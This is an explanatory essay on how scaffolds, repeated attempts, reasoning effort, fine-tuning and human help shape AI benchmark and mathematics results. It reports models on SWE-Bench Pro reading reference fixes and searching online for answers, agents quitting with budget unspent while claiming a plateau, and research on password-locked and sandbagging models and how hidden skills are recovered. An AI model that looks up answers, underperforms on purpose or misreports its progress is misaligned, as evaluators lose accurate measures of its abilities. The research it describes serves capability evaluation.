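ARC Prize at first kept purpose-built scaffolds off its official leaderboard. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation wanted to see how a model handles a problem nobody has prepared it for, much as a person does when they walk into the testing centre. Scores from a scaffold full of advice about the games would measure its designers' ingenuity.

Its main evidence came from a scaffold that researchers at Duke University had developed on three of the public games. On a variant of another public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it. On yet another it scored 0.0% both ways. The foundation concluded that gains from engineered scaffolds don't carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked on, so the 97.1% is itself a gain on an unseen game. The pair of results shows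 that the benefit carried over unevenly. (In December Alexis Fox, the lead researcher on the Duke scaffold, and her co-authors won ARC Prize's award for the best paper with a method that lets a model search its complete history with code.)

ARC Prize now publishes two scores because, according to its testing policy, the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while the adapter uses the memory features the provider built. Chollet acknowledged to The Decoder that letting each provider use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

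One argument that the standard harness handicapped OpenAI's models is that OpenAI trains them to reason privately, act, and then read their earlier reasoning before they act again. Removing that reasoning puts a model in a situation it rarely encounters in training or use. It also makes the comparison with people less fair. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* stresses that people and AI systems received identical information, but a person also remembers why they made their last move.

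Defenders of a common scaffold can fairly reply that the standard harness allows memory. A model can write notes, and choosing what to write down is a useful skill. Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% that way. Adapters also differ between companies and store the reasoning in a form outsiders can't inspect, so a difference between two adapter scores could come from the models or from the companies' memory systems. The adapter scores are also all near the ceiling at present, so they hardly separate the models.

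However, a common interface can still favor some models over others. Gemini 4 Argon gained 48 points from its adapter and GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30, so the standard harness lowers some models' scores much more than others'. It ranks models by how well they play when their only memory is their own notes. That is reasonable to measure, but a customer who uses the model with its normal memory settings will want the adapter score.

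Astra needed the adapter to score 99.9%, but Constantin goes too far in attributing the score to a harness and not the model. The adapter returns the model's own earlier reasoning to it and contains nothing about the games, and by default ARC Prize gives models no tools or code execution. A provider's memory settings are also part of the product it sells. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the most general ideas from scaffolds would be built into the companies' products, as step-by-step reasoning was with o1.

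The case for crediting a system is stronger for Berman's set-up and for AVO. Both let the model run programs, and the scoring rule does not count simulated moves, whereas the human testers had no computer to simulate the game on. A score of 100% for either set-up means that a model with a computer needed no more counted moves than a person without one.

### The four questions applied to the scaffolds

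None of the scaffolds appears to have given a model the solution to a game, which is the first thing to check when deciding whether help revealed an ability or supplied one. The scaffolds differ in how much they told the model about the kind of task. The adapter and Berman's set-up gave almost no guidance, AVO's interface drew on another team's work on these games, and Schema prescribed a complete method of play. Schema's reruns also used scoring information, because choosing them required knowing which games had scored below 80.

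Retained reasoning and compaction alone clearly don't solve the games. Sol, the weaker model, had both in OpenAI's test and scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra had both in the adapter and scored close to 100% on the semi-private ones. The game sets differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In Berman's set-up, Opus 5 led Sol by more than 22 points, but under Schema the Claude models led Sol by fewer than 4. Schema's prescribed method may have made up for more of what Sol lacked, though the second chances and the ceiling at 100% could also have narrowed the gap. NVIDIA reports AVO's score with only one model, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

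Astra's adapter result has the best claim to passing a held-out test. OpenAI had described the two settings in July, using the public games, and ARC Prize then ran the model on games that outsiders can't study. The near-perfect scores from Berman, NVIDIA, Schema and Strands Agents all come from the public set, which *ARC-AGI-3* rejects as a measure of progress because designers can tailor their systems to it. However, Tufa Labs' 72.56% on the fully private games shows that a purpose-built agent can do well on games its designers have never seen.

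In Berman's experiment, he supplied the computer, the log and the command for making moves, and Opus 5 produced the rest of the help itself. In nine games, it wrote a working simulator, which is close to the approach that Zeng and colleagues had built into Schema a few weeks earlier for older models. A model can't switch on its own memory settings, but a developer can do so with very little work and no knowledge of the games. NVIDIA's engineers designed AVO's supervisor, and nobody has reported whether Opus 5 could build an equivalent or would still reach 100% without one.

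## Repeated attempts, larger budgets and training on the task

On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 5 did much of the practice itself by writing and testing its own programs. A system can also practise in simpler ways, by attempting the same task many times, working longer on each attempt, or training more on similar tasks. These methods can raise a score without anyone rewriting a prompt, but someone usually has to supply something else, such as a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

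### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability $1-p$, and $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, this is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$, so a model that fails four times out of five will usually succeed at least once in ten tries.

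The formula applies to a single task, so using a model's average success rate over a whole benchmark gives too high an answer. If a model solves half the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is 20%, but ten attempts at each task will solve only about half of them. In Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, has an average success rate of 27% on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. From that average, the formula predicts that ten tries would solve 96% of the problems. Using the measured success rate for each problem instead gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

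Researchers therefore estimate pass@k one task at a time. If $c$ of a model's $N$ attempts at a task are correct, the estimate for that task is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $N$ are all wrong. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of the estimates over all tasks.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used this method with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% and cost about $11 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% and cost $39. If the DeepSeek model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on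 each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them, but 44% remained unsolved.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Many of the answers are short numbers, so the model may have reached a lot of them by luck. Luck is a poor explanation for the results of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 of its correct answers to school maths problems and found it valid in more than 90% of cases. On the hardest problems, where at most a tenth of its attempts were correct, the reasoning was valid in 11 of 15 cases, and three of the other four came from a problem with a wrong answer key.

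### Picking the right attempt

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is right, but a user has to choose one answer to submit. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between pass@k and the success rate after selection. The size of the gap depends on who or what selects the answer.

An automatic checker can close the gap completely if it makes no mistakes. The proof checker for Lean, a formal language for mathematics, comes close to this, so one valid proof among 10,000 attempts is as useful as 10,000 valid proofs. Software tests are less reliable because a wrong program can pass them. Suppose a checker accepts a correct answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting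 a correct answer after $N$ attempts is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad a=\tau p, \quad s=\tau p+f(1-p)$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, and $a/s$ is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. With $p = 0.2$ again and a checker that accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, ten attempts give a success rate of about 67%, compared with 89% for a perfect checker. Even with unlimited attempts, the success rate can't exceed about 70%, because about 30% of the attempts the checker accepts are wrong.

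*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured a similar loss by deliberately making a checker less accurate. A small model given 32 attempts at each school maths problem scored 77% with a perfect checker, 53% when the checker gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and 29% when it was wrong 30% of the time. With a checker that looked only at the answer's format, the model scored 21%, no better than picking an answer at random.

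Tests also get less reliable as models improve. Using HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with extra tests for catching errors, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are closer to a correct program. Checkers can also reject good work. For a software agent with only one attempt, requiring an AI checker's approval before submission cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

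The 56% on SWE-bench Lite has a related weakness, because the same tests were used to pick out a successful attempt and to mark it. A programmer with a new bug may not have tests that can identify the right fix. The tests for 11.3% of the problems also sometimes gave different results for the same program.

Majority voting, which Medprompt used, needs no checker. It works if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the right answer on 20% of its attempts and the same wrong answer on 30%, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong, even as pass@k approaches 100%. In Brown and colleagues' experiment on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the voting and scoring methods they tried improved at best from 40.5% to 41.4%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*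 (2024) notes that voting also has little use when no two answers are the same, as with essays.

Asking other models to judge the answers helps in some subjects. Iyengar found that nine judgements instead of one added almost 5 points on graduate-level science questions when there were 64 attempts to choose from. On MATH questions the extra judgements added nothing, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

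A person can also choose among the attempts, but reading 250 of them at five minutes each would take 21 hours. People make the same two kinds of mistake as checkers, so the formula for $S_N$ applies to them too. For work that is better or worse rather than right or wrong, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) uses a simple model. If the chooser's scores correlate with true quality at $\rho$, picking the highest-scoring of $N$ attempts captures a fraction $\rho$ of the gain that a perfect chooser would get. The best of ten drafts is on average about 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one, so a chooser with $\rho = 0.5$ gains about 0.77 standard deviations. The same work argues that human raters become unreliable when a system optimises hard enough for their approval, because it will find outputs that please them without being good.

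The harder it is to recognise a good answer, the more credit whoever chooses among the attempts deserves. Nearly anyone can confirm that a password opens a file, but picking out the one sound medical diagnosis in ten may take a doctor who could have made it without the model.

### Weak use of a budget, or stopping too early

An agent with a large budget may gain little from each unit of it, or may stop with most of it unused. An experiment from June 2026 measured these two problems separately. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems that a hidden judge, another copy of Opus, would score highly. It could test prompts by requesting scores from the judge, with a budget of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 scores. The experimenters called the improvement per score "efficiency" and how much of the budget the agent used "propensity". With larger budgets, the agents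 used more scores in total but a smaller share of the budget.

One prompt included statements that the agent could learn the judge's taste and that near-perfect results were possible, along with an instruction to keep testing different ideas. Agents given this prompt improved more per score but didn't obtain more scores. For GPT-5.5 with a budget of 1,000, adding only the sentences about what was possible raised the final result from 0.13 to 0.41 on the experiment's own scale.

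Handoffs mainly dealt with early stopping. Whenever an agent submitted its work, the scaffold shut it down and started a new one with the latest prompt, a summary and all the earlier test results. With handoffs, the agents used more of the largest budget. They also learned more from each score. Agents were already using almost all of the 1,000 budget, but a version with five short shifts still improved the results. The agents in that version wrote about 2.4 times as much text, so they were apparently thinking harder about each result. Handoffs and the prompt together roughly doubled the final evaluation score at every budget.

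Demanding more work was much less effective. When the scaffold blocked agents from finishing until they had spent 95% of their budget, they wasted scores retesting old prompts in huge batches. When it answered every submission with an instruction to work harder, the agent in 13 of 15 runs eventually declared that it had run out of improvements or reached a plateau, on average with more than half the budget unspent.

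The handoff is good evidence that Opus had been underperforming, since it contained no information about the judge. The prompt is less clear evidence because, although it didn't reveal what the judge liked, it told the agent that a very good solution existed, which someone working on an open problem wouldn't know. The experiment covers only five judges and one kind of task, in which an agent can measure its progress at every step. Agents may have better reasons to stop early on tasks where they can't measure their progress.

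### What more reasoning effort buys

A simpler way to enlarge the budget is to raise the reasoning-effort setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at several settings on four benchmarks, keeping the tasks and prompts the same. Higher effort usually raised the average score. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, scored 75.7% on a 2026 mathematics competition at low effort and 96.7% at extra high. The models had no tools in the competition, so they couldn't look anything up.

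On SWE-Bench Pro, the folder for each software problem included the project's history, which could contain the reference fix, the repair made by the project's programmers. Sol read the reference fix on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. Sun and colleagues then removed the history, blocked most of the internet and ran the same 44 tasks again. The table shows the percentage solved by each model that has a low effort setting.

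| Model | Original, low effort | Original, highest effort tested | Corrected, low effort | Corrected, highest effort tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 | 77.3 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6 | 84.1 | 47.7 | 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 56.8 | 50.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9 | 93.2 | 54.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1 | 84.1 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
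| Inkling | 18.2 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 54.5 |

On the corrected tasks, Sol's gain of 16 points disappeared, and the average gain from higher effort across the seven models fell from 29 points to 11. Much of the apparent benefit on this benchmark therefore probably came from finding existing answers. Sol still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of the corrected tasks at extra high effort, compared with 9.1% at low effort, but the restrictions stopped it.

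With 44 tasks and one run per setting, the individual figures are rough. Sol's 59.1% could plausibly be anything from 44% to 72%. Removing the history may also have taken away legitimate clues about how the code works. The drop in scores is harder to dismiss, because all eight models, at their highest setting, scored 11 to 30 points lower on the corrected tasks than on the originals.

At higher effort, a model could solve new tasks but also fail some it had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a command line, Sol gained five tasks and lost eight when its effort setting went from high to extra high. Some of that is chance, since each task had only one run. The increase in cost is more certain. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high.

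Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort setting and retrying at the highest only after a failed check. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%, compared with always using the highest setting. But Sol got a second attempt whenever the benchmark's own checker rejected the first, so part of the gain comes from having two attempts (pass@2). A user without such a checker wouldn't know when to retry.

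### Unlocking a skill or teaching one

Fine-tuning changes the model permanently, while a larger budget affects only a single run. In supervised fine-tuning, a program adjusts the model's weights using worked examples, so that correct outputs become more likely. By Harding and Sharadin's measure, a skill that appears after very little training was probably there already, while one that takes a lot of training was more likely taught.

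Some adjustments are very small. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights and recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, even though 100 weights leave very little room for a new skill. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands of weights recovered 95%. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* substantially improved a model with 32 billion weights with just 29 examples of written reasoning. Versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse. Similarly, worked reasoning in a prompt had helped only large models in 2022.

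Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure how much a model learns. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's error on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example, in bits, and let $L$ be its average error on new examples once training is over. The excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

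Suppose two hypothetical models both start by guessing at four-option questions, which gives an error of 2 bits per question. After 1,000 examples, both have an error of 0.2 bits. If the first reaches that level after five examples, its total error above that level is about 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. If the second improves steadily through all 1,000, its total is about 900 bits. The models' scores match both before and after training, but the first probably had most of the skill already. *Bits That Count* applied the measure to real models and found that eliciting an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

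A small total still doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can rule out a great many possible rules, so a model may learn a simple new rule and still have a small total. Early gains may also come from learning the answer format. The total also depends on the training method and the order of the examples. Many real skills are partly present before training. A model may know the chemistry that a task requires but not the procedure, so the same training unlocks the chemistry and teaches the procedure.

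### Models with a skill that researchers had hidden

Nobody knows for certain which skills an ordinary model had before training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding a skill themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the skill without the password. Because they knew each model's score with the password, they could measure how much of the skill they had recovered.

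When a task required a long answer, such as a program or a mathematical solution, training on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually restored performance on others too, even when the subjects had different passwords. It is hard to explain this as the model learning new material, since examples from one subject contain little about another.

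When the examples came from a weaker model, the method often left performance well below the password level, however many examples there were. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2024 safety tests of Claude 3 had used examples from an earlier Claude, so those tests may have understated what Claude 3 could do. Even good examples left a large gap on one task, which was to explain the mistake in a piece of code.

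They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, only a way to mark the model's own attempts. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions, trained on the best 64, and repeated this up to 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill at programming, but did much worse at mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it hardly ever got anything right. Like pass@k, the method is limited by how often the model succeeds. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 640 attempts have only a 6% chance of including a success to reward.

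Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the signals inside a model while it runs, failed. Le, Tan and Williams-King revisited the comparison in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). (Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can.)

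Le and colleagues changed the operation. If $h$ is the internal signal, $v$ the direction that separates honest from sandbagging behaviour, and $t^*$ the signal's usual position along $v$ when the model is honest, they replaced $h$ with

$$h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^* v$$

The new method moves the signal to the honest position, however far away it starts. In these locked models, accuracy stays low until the signal crosses a threshold and then jumps, so a fixed push can easily fall short. The new method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven locked models, as much as fine-tuning did, without changing any weights. Adding random noise failed on all eleven. On three of the 2025 study's own models, the new method recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed on models trained with "circuit breakers", which divert the internal signals again at every step.

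Le and colleagues, though, needed recordings of the model behaving honestly to find $v$ and $t^*$, and for the locked models they got these by using the password. Two to five pairs of honest and dishonest recordings were enough, but a tester who has never seen a model do the task well may not have even one pair. In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared newer methods with fine-tuning on a few correct examples, which remained a strong baseline.

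These experiments probably make recovery look easier than it would be for a skill that nobody hid on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning. In a small test by Greenblatt and colleagues, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. Good examples are also hardest to find for skills where a model may surpass people. Testers then have to grade the model's attempts instead, which works only if they can recognise a good attempt and the model produces one often enough.

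## How much human work lies behind the results

Besides grading a model's attempts, people pick the problem, build the set-up, choose which outputs to keep, and check or rewrite the published result. They may also suggest ideas for solving the problem.

These five contributions affect how much credit the model deserves in different ways. A person who suggests the decisive idea has done part of the solving. Picking the problem is not part of solving it, but someone who is good at spotting problems a model can solve will make the model look more capable than a random selection would. A set-up can take weeks to build but may then work for thousands of problems, whereas checking usually has to start over with each result.

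### What the engineers' hours bought

METR spent about two to three engineer-weeks building a set-up for each of two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to its time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It gave all the other models the same scaffolds with at most minor changes. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 120 hours for each of the two models. At $143.61 an hour, which Kwa and colleagues use elsewhere as the cost of a Google engineer, that would cost roughly $11,500 to $17,000 per model. The people who attempted the tasks so that METR could time them spent 2,529 hours, more than ten times as long as the tuning took for both models together.

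METR developed its scaffolds on a separate set of practice tasks, which made it harder to tailor them to the quirks of the test tasks. It gave o1 a different scaffold from most other models because o1 seemed to have trouble using tools and responding to feedback from its environment. Kwa and colleagues regard the models' scores as a reasonable lower bound on capability, since more work might have raised them.

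More hours of work on an agent don't reliably raise its score. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, opened two hacking contests to outside AI teams in March 2025. In the first, people and AI agents had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges, and 403 teams registered. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives the results for seven agents, five of them from outside teams, and describes the work behind four of the seven.

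| Agent | Work on the set-up | Challenges solved | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAI | About 500 developer-hours | 19 of 20 | 20 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Standard product with a prompt for the contest | 19 of 20 | 21 |
| Imperturbable | 17 developer-hours | 19 of 20 | 33 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | Palisade's own design, from a five-week project in 2024 | 14 of 20 | 66 |

The developer of Imperturbable spent the 17 hours adapting existing agents and rewriting their prompts. The new prompts discouraged the model from guessing, made it inspect each task before choosing a strategy, and recommended tools it could use more easily.

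The $7,500 prize pool is a poor measure of what the work cost. At METR's hourly rate, CAI's 500 hours would come to about $72,000, though its developers built it for wider use than one contest. Money may not have been the main attraction. Palisade invited nine security startups and none accepted, while CAI's team came forward on its own.

Petrov and Volkov see the results as evidence for crowdsourcing elicitation. Palisade had used React&Plan to choose the challenges, expecting AI to solve about half, and outsiders then solved nearly all of them. But Palisade's barely modified Claude Code did as well as the best outsiders, so a quick in-house trial of a second product would have shown the same thing.

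CAI's extra engineering may have mattered more in the second contest, which had 62 challenges and 8,129 registered human teams. CAI solved 20 challenges and came 859th, roughly in the top tenth, while Palisade's Claude Code solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges required contact with other machines, and Palisade had not designed its set-up for that.

Developers' own tests can miss abilities in the same way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to bring out greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

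### Handing the tuning to a program

A program can now do much of the rewriting and retesting that fills an engineer's weeks. *GEPA* (2025) presents one such method, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. A person supplies a starting prompt, a set of tasks and a way to mark the results. The program then works as follows:

1. It tries the starting prompt on a group of comparison tasks and records the score on each one. This prompt is the first member of a pool.
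2. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a few practice tasks. It keeps the model's reasoning and any error messages along with the marks. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.
3. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. If the new version does better on the same practice tasks, the program tests it on all the comparison tasks and adds it to the pool.
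5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has used up its rollouts, and returns the prompt with the best average score.

"Pareto" refers to how the program picks a prompt in step 2. It chooses among all prompts with the top score on at least one task, even if their averages are poor. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1 to 4 and prompt B solves tasks 1, 2 and 5. A has the better average, but B contains some instruction that works on task 5, and a program that always built on A might never find it again.

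Learning from written records should take fewer attempts than reinforcement learning, mainly because a record can show why an attempt failed, while reinforcement learning usually gets one number from each attempt. Across six tasks, GEPA, a prompt optimiser that learns from such records, beat a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer attempts, or rollouts. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, so 35 times fewer would be about 700. GEPA also beat MIPROv2, the leading automatic prompt optimiser at the time, by more than 10%.

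These comparisons are all with other automatic methods, so they don't measure how many hours of an engineer's time GEPA replaces. Somebody still has to collect the tasks and decide how to mark them. The program can also fit a prompt to the quirks of its tasks much faster than a person can, so its final score needs to be checked on tasks that neither step 1 nor step 2 has used.

Models have also done some scaffold design, which is harder than rewriting a prompt. One METR task asks an agent to write prompts and a scaffold for GPT-3.5, an old model, so that it solves as many programming problems as possible. A program scores the result on 175 held-out problems. The task is one of seven research tasks that take a human expert about eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues found that across all seven, o3 matched the experts' average score in about 40% of its runs and o1 in 7%. They give no separate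 figure for scaffold design.

By 2026, models were setting up their own tools and helpers in the course of other tasks. Opus 5, for example, wrote programs for itself while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. As a result, some of the human work has shifted from writing prompts and tools to designing the process in which the model writes them. In the June experiment, Opus 4.6 tuned prompts for a smaller model. The experimenters no longer wrote those prompts, but they had to design the handoffs that kept Opus from stopping early.

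### From coaching to a single prompt

OpenAI's mathematical work needed less human prompting as 2026 went on. In February, the company tried First Proof, ten research problems whose authors had solved them but not published the answers. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes a "chaotic sprint" in which people prompted the model in ways that broke the rules. OpenAI judged at least five of the ten proofs probably correct, and changed its mind about another it had first thought right.

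OpenAI then wrote prompt patterns meant to simulate what its staff had typed by hand, and came to believe that a simple prompting strategy would be enough for such problems. If fixed prompts can replace the staff, then the staff mostly contributed general coaching, such as asking the model to recheck a step, rather than ideas about a particular problem.

First Proof's organisers tested four systems on a second set of ten problems between March and June. The best got six or seven basically right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, it was a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not designed to search for proofs or to attack this problem. The company had been trying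 it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

An internal version of Astra solved more open problems in August. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens, or $200 per problem, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That doesn't include the time of the people who then prepared the manuscripts with the same model. The model afterwards translated each argument into Lean.

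### Three cases from August to October

The table below compares three cases on the five contributions. The first is a new lower bound concerning the Riemann zeta function, which Anthropic published in August. The second is the work on two classic computing problems in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), completed in October. The third is OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October. Most of the figures for that case come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

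| Human contribution | Zeta function | 3SUM and shortest paths | OpenAI's October release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the problem | A staff member named the Riemann hypothesis | An employee set a problem in cryptography | OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems |
| Supplying ideas | Mostly encouragement | None during the session | Mostly a single prompt, with the prompts public for ten proofs |
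| Building the set-up | Claude Code, in which Claude directed about 60 subagents | An internal research model | A single agent for most results |
| Selecting outputs | Claude's subagents refereed one another | Anthropic took the algorithm to two specialists | OpenAI published results on 372 problems |
| Checking or rewriting | Two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the work | The specialists rewrote and extended it, then a model checked it in Lean | Complete Lean certificates for 42% of the problems |

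In both of Anthropic's cases, Claude produced a result on a different problem from the one the person named. In the first, staff member Jarred Sumner asked for "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, then still unsolved, and got the lower bound. In the second, the employee asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that are secure only if a certain problem is hard, and Claude instead found a faster way to solve that kind of problem.

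Sumner is not a mathematician and left the mathematical choices to Claude. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and for a day and a half it directed subagents that ran 2,400 commands and thousands of numerical checks. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks they helped Claude get over its initial doubt that it could make progress. The messages contained no mathematics, but in sending them Sumner chose to continue after 650 failures. The whole effort used 31 million output tokens. A very simple program could send the same messages.

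The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of human help. Sumner sent many messages with almost no content, whereas one long prompt could contain an outline of the proof. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. For the 362 problems without a published prompt, outsiders can't tell how much the prompt contained. OpenAI's statement also doesn't specify how many results needed more than one prompt.

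### Borrowed ideas and new ones

The work on 3SUM and shortest paths is the best documented of the three, and it shows which ideas came from people and which from the model. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. The shortest-paths problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of $n$ points. Textbook methods take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps, and after decades of small improvements, many researchers worked on the assumption that the exponents 2 and 3 could not be lowered. The new algorithm reduces them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

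Its core is a way to compute selected entries in the product of two thin matrices, of sizes $N \times D$ and $D \times N$, where $D$ is far smaller than $N$. The full product has $N^2$ entries. Suppose only $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ of them matter.

| Method | Approximate number of operations |
| --- | --- |
| Compute each wanted entry separately | $N^2\sqrt{D}$ |
| Compute the whole product by the best fast method | Slightly more than $N^2$ |
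| New algorithm | $N^2/D^{0.063}$ |

The new algorithm starts from a fast multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the operations used only to compute the unwanted entries. Coppersmith's method uses an identity by Arnold Schönhage, which turned out to have the right structure. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, two leading specialists, had tried the same kind of approach with other algebraic identities and failed, so Claude probably did more than apply a known procedure.

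People's earlier work was still indispensable. Over many years, researchers found ways to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into other problems, mainly to show that those problems were hard too. The same conversions now turn a fast method for thin matrices into a fast method for 3SUM. But any mathematician builds on published work, so people can only meaningfully be said to have supplied ideas for an AI result if they gave the model those ideas for that attempt. Nobody did so in this session, which produced 16 million output tokens.

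Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the algorithm and replaced one of Claude's steps with conversions from the literature. They also derived a version that answers questions about single entries as they arrive, and used it to refute three more conjectures. Anthropic offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude, which helped with writing, figures and checking details. Their work made the result easier to understand and extended it, but the algorithm Anthropic brought to them was already enough to refute both hypotheses.

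### Checking, rewriting and understanding

Checking has also become partly automatic. Before anyone else examined the zeta result, Claude had subagents look for counterexamples, search 54 papers for earlier versions of it, and prove it again from scratch. According to Anthropic, Claude then recommended that a human number theorist validate the work. In the 3SUM case, a model checked the main theorems in Lean after the paper was complete. Lean verifies that each step follows, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians care about.

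OpenAI's October release left more of this work to its readers. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Within four days, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research mathematics. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better citations and explanations in future releases.

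The human work that remains is largely understanding the results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 groups of results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. A proof can be correct without anyone understanding it, but people need to understand the ideas if they want to use them themselves rather than leave that to AI models too.

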